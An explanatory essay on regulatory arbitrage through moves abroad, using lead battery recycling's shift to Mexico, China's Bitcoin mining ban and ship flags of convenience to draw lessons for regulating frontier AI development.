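# Moving risky research and production abroad to escape regulation: precedents and their lessons for AI

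## How a move abroad can escape a rule, and what can stop it

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity so that looser rules apply to it. In one common kind, a company or scientist facing a strict rule in one country moves the work, its legal home or its customers to a country without that rule. Manufacturers, shipowners, drug companies and clinics have all done this. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time, could do the same if one country regulated training and another did not. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) argues that governments and companies will have to trade off the risk of arbitrage against the risk of fragmentation, in which each market has its own rules.

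Legal scholars use the term "regulatory arbitrage" for more than moves abroad. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman 2019) collects definitions that all involve designing an activity to get a particular legal treatment, which sometimes happens within one country. For example, Uber classes its drivers as non-employees, which exploits a difference between two legal categories rather than the difference between two places that a move abroad exploits.

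### Three ways to leave

A firm can move the activity itself by closing a plant in the home state (the country whose rule it wants to escape) and opening one in the host state (the country with the looser rule). The jobs move with the plant, along with whatever danger the rule was meant to control.

A company can also move only its legal home. In a tax inversion, as Pollman describes it, a corporation shifts its legal domicile to a lower-tax country but keeps substantial operations where they were. The founders of Kazaa, a music-sharing program of the early 2000s, started it in the Netherlands and, after litigation there, sold it to a company that had incorporated in Vanuatu, a Pacific island state with no copyright law. Before the EU's data protection law took effect, Facebook rewrote its terms and conditions to transfer responsibility for the data of 1.5 billion users from its Irish office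 to its American headquarters, where privacy law was less strict. Shipowners have long used flags of convenience, registering vessels in countries with which they have little or no other connection.

Sometimes the customer travels instead. Someone whose home state bans fireworks drives over the border, buys a box and drives home. The seller has broken no rule, so the home state has to enforce its ban against many individual buyers, most of whom it will never detect.

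### Rules and hooks

Whether a move abroad escapes a rule depends partly on what the rule governs. A process rule governs how people do or make something, such as a limit on the smoke from a bakery's chimney. A product rule governs what people may sell or use, such as a limit on the salt in bread. A baker who moves across the border escapes the smoke limit, but the salt limit still applies to any bread she sends back.

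States can also regulate conduct outside their territory through legal ties, or hooks. A market-access hook is a condition that a product, ship or service must meet before it may enter the home market. California, for example, bars the sale of eggs from caged hens wherever the farm is. The condition concerns how the eggs are produced, even though they look the same either way. A state can apply this kind of rule to goods made abroad if it is willing to turn away those that don't comply.

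A nationality hook binds a state's citizens or companies wherever they act. An American living in Lisbon generally still has to file a US tax return. A funding hook is a condition that follows public money abroad. For example, a student who takes a government scholarship to a foreign university may have to keep reporting her marks to the government that funds her. With a supply hook, the state controls an input the activity needs. The United States requires export licences for many night-vision goggles, so a hunting guide abroad who wants a pair depends on American permission. Export controls on advanced chips work the same way.

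Each way of enforcing a rule abroad has a weakness. Exclusion from a country's market doesn't deter a firm that sells nothing there. People can change citizenship and companies can reincorporate elsewhere, though both steps have drawbacks. A private donor can replace a public grant, and control over an input lasts only until someone else sells a good enough substitute.

### When a move pays

Rational market participants, according to Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, keep up regulatory arbitrage until its expected costs outweigh its expected benefits. A simple version of that rule for a move abroad needs four quantities. Let C be the yearly cost of complying with the home rule and M the yearly cost of moving, with one-off expenses spread over the years. V is the yearly value of the home market to the firm, and p is the chance that the move will cost the firm that market. The firm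 moves when

C > M + pV

Suppose C = 50, M = 20 and V = 400, in millions of dollars. If the home state cannot shut the firm out of its market, p is 0 and the right-hand side is 20, so the firm moves and saves $30 million a year. If p is 0.1, the expected loss of the market adds 40, which brings the right-hand side to 60, and the firm stays. The firm breaks even at p = (C − M)/V, which here is 30/400, or 0.075, about a one-in-thirteen chance of exclusion.

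The result depends heavily on V, the amount the firm earns at home. A firm that earns 100 at home instead of 400 will stay only if the chance of exclusion reaches 0.3. A firm that earns 20 will leave even if exclusion is certain, because 20 + 20 is less than 50.

If the state actually enforces a nationality hook, the firm still pays C after it leaves, plus M, so it gains nothing by moving. A supply hook raises M, and makes it infinite if the host state cannot get the input at all. A funding hook works much like a market-access hook, with the grant in place of V.

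The incentive to move abroad persists over time. In ordinary financial arbitrage, traders buy where an asset is cheap and sell where it is expensive until the two prices meet. Partnoy's main point is that regulatory arbitrage lacks this correction. He imagines a bank that owns a $100 share and must hold extra capital against it, at a cost of 1%, so the share costs the bank $101 in all. A derivative with the same economic substance and a 0.5% charge costs $100.50. The 50-cent gap lasts as long as the two charges differ, however much anyone trades. By the same logic, a rule that made it worthwhile for one factory to leave last year makes it worthwhile for a similar factory to leave this year. The incentive ends when a government changes the rule or finds a hook that lets it reach the activity abroad.

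The formula omits a good deal. Pollman asks why companies do not make more use of the many legal differences around the world, and reputation is part of her answer. In 2017 London's transport authority refused Uber a new licence, citing, among other reasons, software the company had used to evade regulators elsewhere. Uber won the licence back on appeal in 2018, for a shorter term than usual and after accepting an independent board for its British operations. Uber stayed in London, so the case is only indirect evidence about moves abroad. Pollman adds that public disapproval works only where the public can see what the company is doing.

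Staff are another omission. A firm that moves abroad for one law must also accept the country's other conditions, including the local supply of capital and skilled people, and its executives may not want to live there. An accountant could include some of this in M, but the loss of a research team that refuses to relocate is hard to estimate in advance.

A company that expects to need government approvals later has a reason not to anger the government now. But p also depends on politics, because a state that shuts a firm out deprives its own residents of the product, and the more they want it, the less believable the threat is. C can change too, since a firm with no intention of leaving may announce that it will leave in order to get the rule weakened.

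### Rival predictions

Theorists disagree about how governments respond when firms can escape rules by moving abroad. The most pessimistic prediction is a race to the bottom. The phrase comes from American company law, where critics said Delaware had won so many incorporations by favouring managers over shareholders. In Swire's account of environmental law, each state cuts its standards below the level that would serve it best, hoping to attract industry. The formula shows why a government might do this. When p is close to zero, the state can keep the firm only by lowering C to M.

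Researchers have found less of this than the theory implies. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, the introduction to a volume of essays on globalisation and national regulation, reports that virtually all scholars who have examined the claim dispute it. Holzinger and Sommerer (2011) tested it on environmental policy in 24 countries between 1970 and 2005 and found a clear race to the top. One explanation is that environmental rules often cost too little to justify a move. However, some plants may still have left while standards rose, since a government may find it easier to tighten a rule once the plants that would have fought it have gone.

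David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, named the upward movement the California effect in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. His example is car emissions, and Josephson's *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* quotes it at length. In 1970 Congress allowed California to set stricter emission standards than the rest of the country. In 1990 it raised the national standards to California's level and let California go further again, and by 1994 twelve eastern states were asking to adopt the newest Californian standards. In this case other governments copied the rule, but the effect can also work without any new law, when firms apply the strict standard everywhere for convenience. Josephson's example is the cancer warnings that California's Proposition 65 requires on many products. Shoppers in other states see them too, because it is cheaper to label everything than to sort goods by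 destination.

California's lead may not extend far beyond cars. In *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, Fredriksson and Millimet (2002) looked at what US states spent on reducing pollution between 1977 and 1994 and found that California played at best a minor role. The two findings may be compatible, because car standards are rules about products, while much of the spending on pollution control goes toward changing how factories run.

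Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, applied the idea to the European Union, whose standards firms adopt worldwide even though no other government has agreed to them. She names five conditions. The first is market size, which matters only relative to a firm's alternatives. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, points out that an EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars changed what Korean and Japanese manufacturers made but had little effect on American manufacturers, who sold almost no cars in Europe. The second condition is regulatory capacity, which means the expertise to write rules and the power to punish those who break them. The third is a preference for strict standards, which can lapse. By her account, the United States set the world's norms for consumer and environmental protection until the 1980s, and then Europe overtook it.

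Her fourth condition is that the targets be inelastic, meaning they cannot easily leave. Consumers mostly stay where they are, while capital is far more mobile. Bradford also counts a shipping company's choice of flag as mobile. The fifth condition, non-divisibility, holds when a firm cannot sensibly keep one standard for the strict market and another for everyone else. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gives the example of mergers, since two companies cannot merge in one country and remain separate in another. Non-divisibility explains why a standard spreads to other markets. A state that only wants to stop firms from dodging its rule does not need non-divisibility, provided that the firms still need to sell in its market.

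In *Interjurisdictional Competition and Regulatory Advantage*, Dale Murphy (2005) argues that rules on production processes tend to become laxer and rules on market access stricter, while in some fields national differences persist. In concentrated industries, dominant producers press for whichever rules give them an advantage. Asset specificity, the degree to which an investment loses value outside its present use, also matters. Where it is low, countries compete by loosening their rules. Murphy drew on case studies of offshore banking, capital requirements and infant formula, and he does not claim that his propositions fully explain any single case.

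Labour rights fit Murphy's scheme awkwardly. They are process rules, and nobody can tell from a shirt whether the people who sewed it had a union. Yet Greenhill and co-authors found that labour rights in exporting countries depend more on the labour rights of their trading partners than on how much they trade. If that is right, foreign buyers can sometimes raise a process standard. Murphy's distinction still gives the best first guess about a mobile activity, because it focuses on whether the rule applies where the work happens or where the result goes.

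### Four questions for any case

The theories predict tendencies, and both sides in a fight over regulation have reasons to misdescribe a particular departure. Four questions help to sort the cases:

- Did the activity move?
- Was the rule the cause?
- Did harm follow it?
- Did the home rule change?

The answers distinguish three outcomes. Leakage means that the activity moved because of the rule and continues abroad without the home state's safeguards, so the harm, or the risk of it, moved with it. Rollback means that the home state weakened its rule because the activity had moved or might move. Containment means that a hook stopped the move or made the activity abroad meet the home standard.

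Leakage and rollback can occur together, when a government loses an industry and then relaxes the rule to win it back. A believable threat to leave may also be enough to cause rollback, even if no firm has left. Containment is the hardest of the three to observe, because a firm that stays because of a hook looks much like one that never considered leaving.

Evidence that a rule caused a firm to move is usually thin. Firms also move for cheaper labour, land or electricity, and a company that left for cheaper electricity may still blame the regulator. The best evidence is a comparison with similar firms that the rule did not cover. Without one, timing can help. A plant closure before the rule took effect, or years after, is weak evidence that the rule caused the move.

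## Moving the plant: battery recycling and Bitcoin mining

The US Clean Air Act lets researchers compare similar factories under different rules, a comparison that most accounts of departing factories lack. Under the Act's 1970 amendments, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits for common air pollutants and checks each year which counties exceed them. In a county over the limit, a factory that emits the pollutant must install state-of-the-art controls on anything new and usually has to retrofit its old equipment. In a county under the limit, new investments need cheaper controls and existing plants face almost no rules. Two steelmakers of the same size can therefore face very different rules in the same year, depending on where their mills are.

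### How much production leaves

Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, used these differences to test whether strict rules at home push American multinationals to produce abroad. (FDI is foreign direct investment, such as buying or building a factory in another country.) She followed multinationals from 1966 to 1999 and found that regulated firms increased their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%.

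Hanna (2006) explains these percentages in the working-paper version of the article. On average, 6% of a firm's American plants in a given industry fell under the strict rules. The 5.3% is the predicted growth in foreign assets when a firm goes from having no such plants to having that average share. Across all the firms, the extra foreign investment came to about 0.6% of the multinationals' domestic assets in polluting industries.

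That is a small shift abroad, though a uniform national rule might cause a larger one. A firm in a strict county could move to a laxer county instead of a foreign country, and Hanna's method doesn't count such a move as a departure. She therefore calls her estimate a lower bound for a rule that applies everywhere. But she studied only companies that produced abroad at some point in those 33 years, and a manufacturer with no foreign experience would probably respond less.

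Comparing firms without accounting for lasting differences between them can exaggerate the effect. When she did this, her estimate was more than twice as large. Big companies, for instance, may be more likely both to own a regulated plant and to invest overseas, regardless of what the EPA does.

Two of her other results matter for hooks. The heavily regulated firms did not favour developing countries, so most of them were probably not looking for the weakest rules. Their imports from their own foreign affiliates seemed to rise, but the estimate was too imprecise to rely on. If the affiliates' goods went to foreign customers, the United States would have had no imports to stop at the border.

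### Lead across the Mexican border

An average over dozens of industries can hide one that moved abroad quickly. In *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*, Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen (2022) found that car battery recycling was such an industry. Recyclers recover lead from old batteries for use in new ones, and in 2009 they produced about 90% of the refined lead made in the United States. Their plants also released lead into the air. Lead harms the developing brain, and American health authorities have not identified a safe level of lead in children's blood.

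In January 2009 the EPA cut its limit on lead in outdoor air from 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre to 0.15, while Mexico kept its limit at 1.5. The change particularly affected battery recyclers. Of the ten American plants with average readings above the new limit in 2007, eight recycled batteries.

Tanaka and colleagues cite an estimate that compliance would have cost 14 plants a total of $9.6 million a year, or roughly $700,000 each. In the earlier formula, C was modest, but M was tiny because nobody had to dismantle a smelter. A company with old batteries to sell could send them to existing plants in Mexico, and the air-quality limit didn't prevent this because p was zero.

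The Basel Convention on hazardous waste narrowed the choice of destination. The United States has never ratified it, and countries that have are in principle barred from trading such waste with countries that haven't, unless the two have a separate agreement. The United States had agreements only with Canada and Mexico.

Exports of used batteries to Mexico were roughly flat from 2005 to 2008, then rose fourfold between January 2009 and the end of 2014. A statistical test placed the break in the series between May and August 2009. Value added at Mexican recycling plants (sales minus purchased inputs) grew by 62% between 2003 and 2008, slightly less than the average for similar metal industries. Over the next five years it grew by 243%, while the average for those industries fell slightly.

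Airborne lead near the American plants fell by about 44% at monitors where the new limit required a cut, relative to monitors where it didn't. Five of the fifteen recycling plants operating in 2007 had closed by the end of 2014, and national output of recycled lead fell by 13%. Output would have fallen further if Johnson Controls, a car-parts maker that had already built a recycling plant in Mexico, had not also opened one in South Carolina.

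Tanaka and colleagues looked for harm in Mexico by comparing babies whose mothers lived within two miles of a recycling plant with babies whose mothers lived two to four miles away. They measured the share of babies with low birth weight, usually defined as under 2.5 kilograms. After 2009, that share rose by 2 percentage points near the plants relative to the area farther away, from a starting level of 9.5%.

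Almost all of that increase came from hospitals run by the Ministry of Health, which mainly serve people outside the social security system. The rise in those hospitals was 4.8 points on a base of 12.8%, and the average baby weighed 38.5 grams less. These figures come from comparing mothers who gave birth in the same hospital in the same year, which removes much of the difference between rich and poor neighbourhoods. Tanaka and colleagues found no significant effect in private hospitals or in public ones that serve workers with formal jobs.

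The evidence is weakest on airborne lead. Mexico did not systematically measure it outside the capital in those years, so nobody can confirm that babies near the plants were exposed to more of it. Output figures exist only for every fifth year and cover 8 plants in 2003 and 15 in 2013. The effect on birth weight is also large compared with what most pollution studies find. An American study of industrial plant openings, which Tanaka and colleagues discuss, found that the rate of low birth weight rose by only 0.2 percentage points among mothers living within a mile. Tanaka and colleagues reply that battery recyclers emit unusually large amounts of a very toxic metal and that the Mexican mothers had little access to good care.

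Even so, the timing is hard to explain without the American rule. The rate of low birth weight near the plants showed no obvious upward trend before 2009, then jumped that year. A stricter American standard for emissions from recycling plants came only in 2012, too late to have started the shift.

Battery recycling moved to Mexico, very probably because of the American rule, and harm followed. The United States did not weaken the rule, so this is a case of leakage without rollback. Mexico tightened its own requirements for recycling plants in January 2015, after several reports and press accounts had drawn attention to the danger.

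The United States could have controlled at least part of this trade. The Mexican plants wanted American scrap, so Washington could have allowed exports only to plants that met the American limit. American inspectors would still have needed some way to check the air in Mexico.

### Why national totals barely register it

Battery recycling is a counterexample to the view, held by many economists and policymakers, that regulation has not driven polluting factories to developing countries. Tanaka and colleagues quote the World Bank's 2020 *World Development Report*, which said of such a flight that "this has not happened." The World Bank had respectable evidence for the broad claim, mostly from studies of why American factories became so much cleaner.

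Shapiro and Walker (2015), in *Why is Pollution from U.S. Manufacturing Declining?*, start from an accounting identity. Let Z be total pollution from manufacturing, X total output, κ the share of each product s in that output, and e the pollution per dollar of that product:

Z = X · Σ κₛeₛ

Pollution can fall because factories make less overall, switch to cleaner products, or make the same products more cleanly. Suppose a country makes $50 million of steel, producing 2 tonnes of pollution per million dollars, and $50 million of furniture, producing none, so it emits 100 tonnes in total. If half the steelmaking moves abroad and furniture production of equal value replaces it, emissions fall to 50 tonnes. They fall by the same amount if the steelmaking stays and the mills fit filters that catch half the pollution. Researchers can distinguish the two cases only by looking in detail at what the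 country still makes.

Between 1990 and 2008, emissions of the main air pollutants from American factories fell by 60% while output grew. Shapiro and Walker calculated what the 2008 product mix would have emitted if pollution per dollar had stayed at its 1990 level for each of 1,440 products. They found that changes in the mix explained almost none of the fall. According to a summary of their work by Microeconomic Insights, factories were making equally dirty types of products in 2008 but had found cleaner ways to make them, and American imports from China were not especially concentrated in dirty industries.

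The identity does not explain why the methods changed, so Shapiro and Walker modelled how firms trade off production against pollution control. They used the model to infer the pollution tax that would have led firms to behave as they did. This implied tax more than doubled. In one version of the paper, they credit regulation with at least 75% of the fall in emissions. That figure depends on a stylised model, but two checks support it. The implied tax on carbon dioxide, which the rules did not then cover, hardly changed, and the implied tax on nitrogen oxides jumped in the states and industries that joined a new emissions trading programme.

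Levinson (2009), in *Technology, International Trade, and Pollution from US Manufacturing*, had already found something similar with industry-level figures: shifting polluting industries overseas explained less than 10% of the cleanup. Levinson (2023), in *Are Developed Countries Outsourcing Pollution?*, reviews the field and concludes that the evidence does not show that regulations cause outsourcing. Rich countries' imports have even shifted towards goods from cleaner industries. He adds that factories in poor countries emit more than factories in rich ones when making similar goods, so trade can raise pollution in poor countries even if regulation did not push production there.

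Levinson's conclusion is too strong if applied to every industry. His earlier paper with Taylor, *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (2008), compared 130 American industries between 1977 and 1986 and found that those whose pollution-control costs rose most also had the largest increases in net imports from Canada and Mexico. More recently, *Exporting Pollution* used company-level data on carbon dioxide and found that multinationals based in countries with strict environmental policies did their polluting in countries with weaker ones, mostly because of tighter rules at home rather than lax rules abroad. But Brunel and Levinson (2021), in *Globalization and Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, found no evidence that greenhouse gas emissions from American manufacturing as a whole had moved into or out of the country.

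Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. A dozen or so recycling plants can move most of their growth to Mexico without changing a national total that includes every oil refinery and paper mill. That total also measures how much cleaner the home country became. Even if moving the work accounts for only a small share of that cleanup, it can expose people living beside the plants abroad to a lot of lead.

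The industries also differ in how easily they can move. Tanaka and colleagues cite earlier research finding that industries with high pollution-control costs tend to be the least mobile. A cement works, for example, sits near its limestone and makes a heavy, cheap product. Battery recycling is an unusual case because used batteries and recovered lead are both easy to ship.

### Charging for carbon at the border

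To counter this kind of leakage, the European Union created the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which makes importers pay for the carbon dioxide that foreign producers emitted while making certain goods, including steel, cement, aluminium and fertiliser. Factories inside the EU already need an allowance for every tonne they emit. The import charge follows the price of those allowances, minus any carbon price the producer has paid at home. From October 2023 until the end of 2025, importers only had to report emissions. The charge applies to goods that enter from 1 January 2026, and the certificates importers must buy to pay it first go on sale in February 2027.

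Suppose a steelmaker emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel and an allowance costs €75. Inside the EU, with no free allowances, it pays €150 per tonne of steel. If it moves to a country with no carbon price and ships all its steel back to the EU, the importer pays the same €150 per tonne, so the move saves nothing. If it ships back only half, it avoids the charge on the other half.

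Before the border charge, the EU's main response to the threat of companies moving abroad was to give exposed industries many of their emissions allowances free, a mild form of rollback. The EU is now phasing out the free allowances for the goods the charge covers, and they are due to end by 2034.

A foreign producer with one clean mill and one dirty mill can get around a border charge by sending the clean steel to Europe and selling the dirty steel elsewhere, which leaves total emissions unchanged. It is also too early to tell whether the charge has kept any factory in Europe. The approach works only if a physical product comes back across the border and its producer can be made to document how it was made.

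### What a Bitcoin miner needs

Bitcoin is a digital currency whose users keep a shared record of payments. Miners run computers that add entries to that record. In each round, the computers compete to solve a numerical puzzle by guessing, and the winning miner receives new coins. Mining requires specialised machines, cheap electricity and an internet connection. Miners don't need to be near customers, because the network pays whoever finds the answer, wherever they are.

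Bitcoin mining machines are small enough for one person to lift. A miner who has to leave can pack them in crates and put them on a plane, as the owner of a rack of AI chips could. Finding a building with enough power at the destination takes longer.

Chinese Bitcoin miners were used to moving. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) presents figures from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group that tracks the industry. The figures show a yearly migration within China, from coal power in Xinjiang to cheap hydropower in Sichuan for the rainy season. During the 2020 wet season, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1%, while Xinjiang's fell from 55.1% to 9.6%. An industry that could relocate between provinces each year could probably also move abroad.

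A coin mined abroad doesn't have to clear customs either. It is an entry in a record that people keep on computers all over the world, and a buyer generally has no reason to care where it was mined. A government can regulate the exchanges where people turn coins into ordinary money, but it would struggle to reject only the coins mined in one country.

A ban in one country also raises the reward for mining everywhere else. The software adjusts the puzzle so that the network issues new coins at a roughly constant rate, however many machines are running. When one country shuts its miners down, the remaining miners share the same supply of new coins among fewer machines. If 38% of the computing power disappears, each remaining machine can expect about 61% more coins once the puzzle has adjusted (1/0.62 ≈ 1.61).

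### China's ban

The Chinese authorities acted in stages, according to Blockworks' *China's Global Bitcoin Hash Power Slips to 0%, Here's Why*. In May 2021 the State Council, China's cabinet, began telling provinces to prepare to halt mining. In June Qinghai province ordered existing operations to close and barred new ones. That month the computing power of the whole Bitcoin network fell by 38%, as Rauchs (2021) reported in *Geographic shift*. The Cambridge figures for each country's share of the total follow.

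| | September 2019 | April 2021 | August 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5% | 46% | about 0% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% |

China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining was falling well before the ban. It dropped by 29.5 percentage points in the 19 months to April 2021, or about 1.6 points a month. At that pace, China would still have had about 40% in August. The ban explains the loss of most or all of those 40 points, but not the earlier decline. Some miners may have left early because they expected trouble. China's share could also have fallen without any miners leaving, if mining grew faster in other countries.

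The same caution applies to the American gain. If every machine in China had stopped in April and nothing had changed elsewhere, the American share would have risen from 16.8% to 31.1%, because 16.8 is 31.1% of the remaining 54 percentage points. Kazakhstan's would have risen from 8.2% to 15.2%. The actual August figures are only a few points higher, so a large part of the apparent migration in the table comes from removing China's machines from the total.

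The network's total computing power is better evidence that machines moved. It regained 20% over July and August, and by early October Rauchs expected it to recover the whole June loss soon. He took this as a sign that some Chinese miners had relocated their equipment. New machines could also have supplied part of the recovery, and the totals don't show how much.

All the country figures also depend on what miners reveal. Most miners join pools, which combine their computing power and share out the coins. Cambridge got its locations from four pools, which together had about 37% of the network's power in the July release, and had to assume that the remaining miners were spread across countries in a similar way. Miners can also appear to be in another country by routing their connections through it. Rauchs thought this probably explained why Ireland and Germany each appeared with more than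 4% of world mining, since he knew of little or no evidence of actual mines there.

After June 2021, miners in China had a much stronger motive to hide. The figure of zero covered only declared operations. Cambridge's next update put China back at about a fifth of world mining by January 2022, second only to the United States. So many machines could hardly have returned under a ban. More probably, many had never left, and their owners took them offline for the summer and then reconnected through foreign servers.

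### What the host countries got

Kazakhstan offered cheap coal power just across the border from Xinjiang. By the autumn of 2021 it was short of electricity, and officials blamed the new Bitcoin mines for much of the extra demand. The grid operator cut supplies to the mines, and from January 2022 the government charged miners a special levy on the power they used. Kazakhstan's share of world mining had already fallen to about 13% that month. Miners could move their machines out as quickly as they had brought them in, and the government had done little to plan for them, so it had to write its rules during a shortage.

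The move probably also made mining dirtier. De Vries and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the carbon emitted per unit of electricity used by Bitcoin miners rose by about 17% between 2020 and August 2021, as miners lost access to Chinese hydropower and used more gas and coal elsewhere. However, their estimate relied on the Cambridge map at a time when it showed no mining in China. If a fifth of the industry was still running there, some of it on hydropower, the true increase was smaller.

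Whether the ban failed depends on what China wanted from it. Blockworks reported that regulators had justified their campaign on grounds of carbon neutrality. If the aim was to protect the climate, the move abroad was leakage, because a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in Kazakhstan does the same damage as one emitted in Xinjiang. If the aim was to free up Chinese power stations or keep Chinese savers away from a volatile currency, a mine reopening in Texas did not defeat it. In either case, China kept the ban after the industry had left.

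China could have slowed Bitcoin mining's recovery abroad by banning exports of mining machines, new or used, since Chinese companies made most of them. A ban would also have hurt some Chinese manufacturers, who had just lost their customers at home.

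## Changing a ship's legal nationality

A shipowner can swap one country's rules for another's by changing the ship's registration, and the ship can go on carrying the same cargo between the same ports. By contrast, a Bitcoin miner who leaves a country has to move the machines and find power somewhere else.

Ships have nationalities because no country owns the high seas and some country's law has to apply there. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives the flag state, the country where a ship is registered, almost exclusive authority over the ship on the high seas. Warships of any country may board a ship that has no nationality.

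Pham (2024) explains in *The Impact of the Flag of Convenience Regime into Shipping Industry* that the flag state inspects the ship, certifies its equipment and crew, and issues its safety and pollution documents. It also sets the minimum crew size, decides whether any crew must be its citizens, and largely determines which labour law covers them. It charges fees and may tax the ship's earnings. Treaties set minimum safety standards, but some flag states sign as few as they can. Butt, Johnson and colleagues report in *15 Years of Shipping Accidents* that these states attract the owners who care most about cutting costs.

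### The genuine link

The Law of the Sea convention requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state. It doesn't define the term, and the same article lets each state set its own conditions for registration. An earlier treaty, from 1958, also required this link without defining it.

A 1986 UN convention would have required a flag state to have either an economic stake in the ownership of its ships or its own sailors on board. Pham notes that, to take effect, the convention needed 40 member countries with a quarter of the world's tonnage between them. It has never come into force, and countries that earn fees from foreign shipowners had little reason to join.

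An international tribunal narrowed the "genuine link" requirement further in 1999. Guinea had arrested the *Saiga*, a tanker flying the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and argued that Saint Vincent couldn't bring a claim for a ship with which it had no genuine link. The tribunal rejected this argument, holding that the requirement exists to make flag states carry out their duties and that other countries cannot use it to challenge a registration. A country that thinks a flag state is neglecting its duties can report the facts to that state, which must then investigate.

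The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, has started work on guidelines for ship registration, partly to deal with fraud. According to UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025), they will not be mandatory. (UNCTAD is the UN's trade and development body.)

### A change of flag, step by step

Suppose a German owner wants to move a grain carrier to Liberia's register. She first needs the consent of the bank that holds the mortgage, because the mortgage has to move to the new register too. She may set up a company to own the ship on paper. Then she sends the Liberian register proof of ownership, proof of insurance and a certificate from a classification society, a private firm that surveys ships. The old register removes the ship from its list. Liberia can issue provisional papers in the meantime so the ship can keep trading.

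The shipowner pays a registration fee and then a yearly charge that depends mostly on the ship's size. Some open registers, which accept foreign owners, promise to register a ship in less than a day, according to Pham. Pham gives the example of the American container line Sea-Land, which had 28 of its 63 ships under foreign flags in 1999 and saved up to $3.5 million per ship per year. In the earlier formula, C can run into millions while M is tiny.

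The crew hoists a new flag and paints a new home port on the stern. The ship gets a new radio call sign, and its officers need the new flag state to recognise their certificates. When the crew's contracts end, the owner can hire cheaper sailors from almost anywhere.

When a ship changes its legal nationality, its hull, engine and real owner stay the same. So does its IMO number, which identifies it for life. The owner's company may still owe tax in the country where it is based, and that country's officials can still inspect the ship when it enters their ports.

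### From Panama to Liberia

American labour law caused some of the first changes of flag. The Seamen's Act of 1915 regulated sailors' hours, pay and food, set standards for lifeboats, and ended imprisonment for desertion. The act put American ships at a cost disadvantage, as Pham recounts, and owners could escape it by switching to Panama's flag. Owners of early ships on that register paid their sailors at Japanese rates, far below Western ones.

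Prohibition gave owners another reason to change a ship's registration. The first foreign ship on Panama's register, the *Belen Quezada*, smuggled alcohol between Canada and the United States. In 1922 two American passenger liners switched to Panama's register so that they could keep serving alcohol.

Liberia's ship register began as an American project. Former US secretary of state Edward Stettinius and his associates designed it, and Liberia adopted the law establishing it in 1948. The US government tolerated such registers partly because American owners promised to make their ships available in wartime. An American company still administers the register under the supervision of Liberia's maritime authority, according to Blueconomy's *La Liberia conquista i mari*.

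Liberia passed Britain as the world's largest register in 1968. Panama later took the lead and held it until June 2023, when Liberia moved ahead again, as Cyprus Mail's *What the world's biggest ship registry could mean for Cyprus* (2026) reports. The Marshall Islands register, also under American control, has become one of the three largest.

The table gives each register's carrying capacity at the start of 2026, from UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026). Deadweight tons measure the weight a ship can carry. Liberia's share is from UNCTAD's latest review, as reported by Cyprus Mail. The other two shares are each register's tonnage divided by the world total of 2.53 billion in Schuler's *A Growing, Aging Global Fleet Faces a New Era of Shipping Disruption* (2026).

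| Register | Million deadweight tons | Share of world capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 447 | 17.7% |
| Panama | 350 | 13.8% |
| Marshall Islands | 318 | 12.6% |

About 71% of the world's shipping capacity now sails under the flag of a country other than the owner's, according to *Ναυτιλία* (2026), published in the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος.

Rules at home are part of the reason owners register ships abroad. Greek owners control more tonnage than those of any other country and keep 88% of it under foreign flags. newmoney's *Στη 10η θέση παγκοσμίως η ελληνική σημαία* lists their long-standing complaints about the Greek flag: slow paperwork, crewing requirements, payments to the seafarers' insurance fund and a shortage of crew. The owners want the rules relaxed, but their complaints do match what open registers offer to fix.

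Owners also change flags for reasons unrelated to labour or safety rules. Panama's fleet shrank by 15% in gross tons (a unit of ship volume) in the first eight months of 2026, according to allAfrica's *Liberia Widens Lead As World's Top Ship Registry* (2026). The Marshall Islands took second place among ship registries. newmoney attributes much of the acceleration in Panama's losses to its dispute with China over the running of port terminals.

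### What the old maritime countries gave up

Several traditional shipping countries responded to their losses with a clear rollback of their rules, opening second registers alongside their national ones. Butt and colleagues describe the second registers as offering more operational freedom and exemption from some taxes, while the national registers keep the older rules.

Norway opened its second register in 1987. Owners who used it could hire foreign sailors on the pay terms of the sailors' home countries, under agreements with foreign unions. The law barred these ships from carrying cargo between Norwegian ports, so coastal shipping stayed under the stricter rules. Denmark followed in 1988. It exempted sailors' wages on the new register from income tax, which let owners pay less for the same take-home wage. It also limited Danish unions to bargaining for sailors who lived in Denmark.

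Ships joined Norway's register quickly, and within about four years the Norwegian flag had regained most of the tonnage it had lost over the previous decade. The new law probably explains much of this recovery, but Norwegian investors were also buying a lot of ships in the late 1980s.

The recovery helped Norwegian seafarers far less. Owners filled many of the jobs, especially below officer rank, with crews from the Philippines and other lower-wage countries. They had originally gone abroad to save on wages in this way. Norway later subsidised the employment of its own seafarers.

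Second registers have had mixed long-run effects on national fleets. At the start of 2025, Norway's second register had 0.8% of world capacity and Denmark's had 1%, according to UNCTAD. Norwegian owners kept 68% of their tonnage under foreign flags and Danish owners 50%, compared with 89% for German owners. Germany has a second register too, so a second register alone doesn't keep a fleet at home. The International Transport Workers' Federation, a global union body, lists the German and French second registers as flags of convenience.

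Governments also cut taxes on shipping companies. Under a tonnage tax, a company pays according to the size of its ships instead of its actual profits. Britain's Finance Act 2000 shows how small the bill can be. For each day, the law assumes a profit per 100 net tons (a measure of cargo space) of 60p on the first 1,000 tons, 45p on the next 9,000 and 30p on the next 15,000. A ship of 25,000 net tons therefore has an assumed profit of

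£6.00 + £40.50 + £45.00 = £91.50 a day

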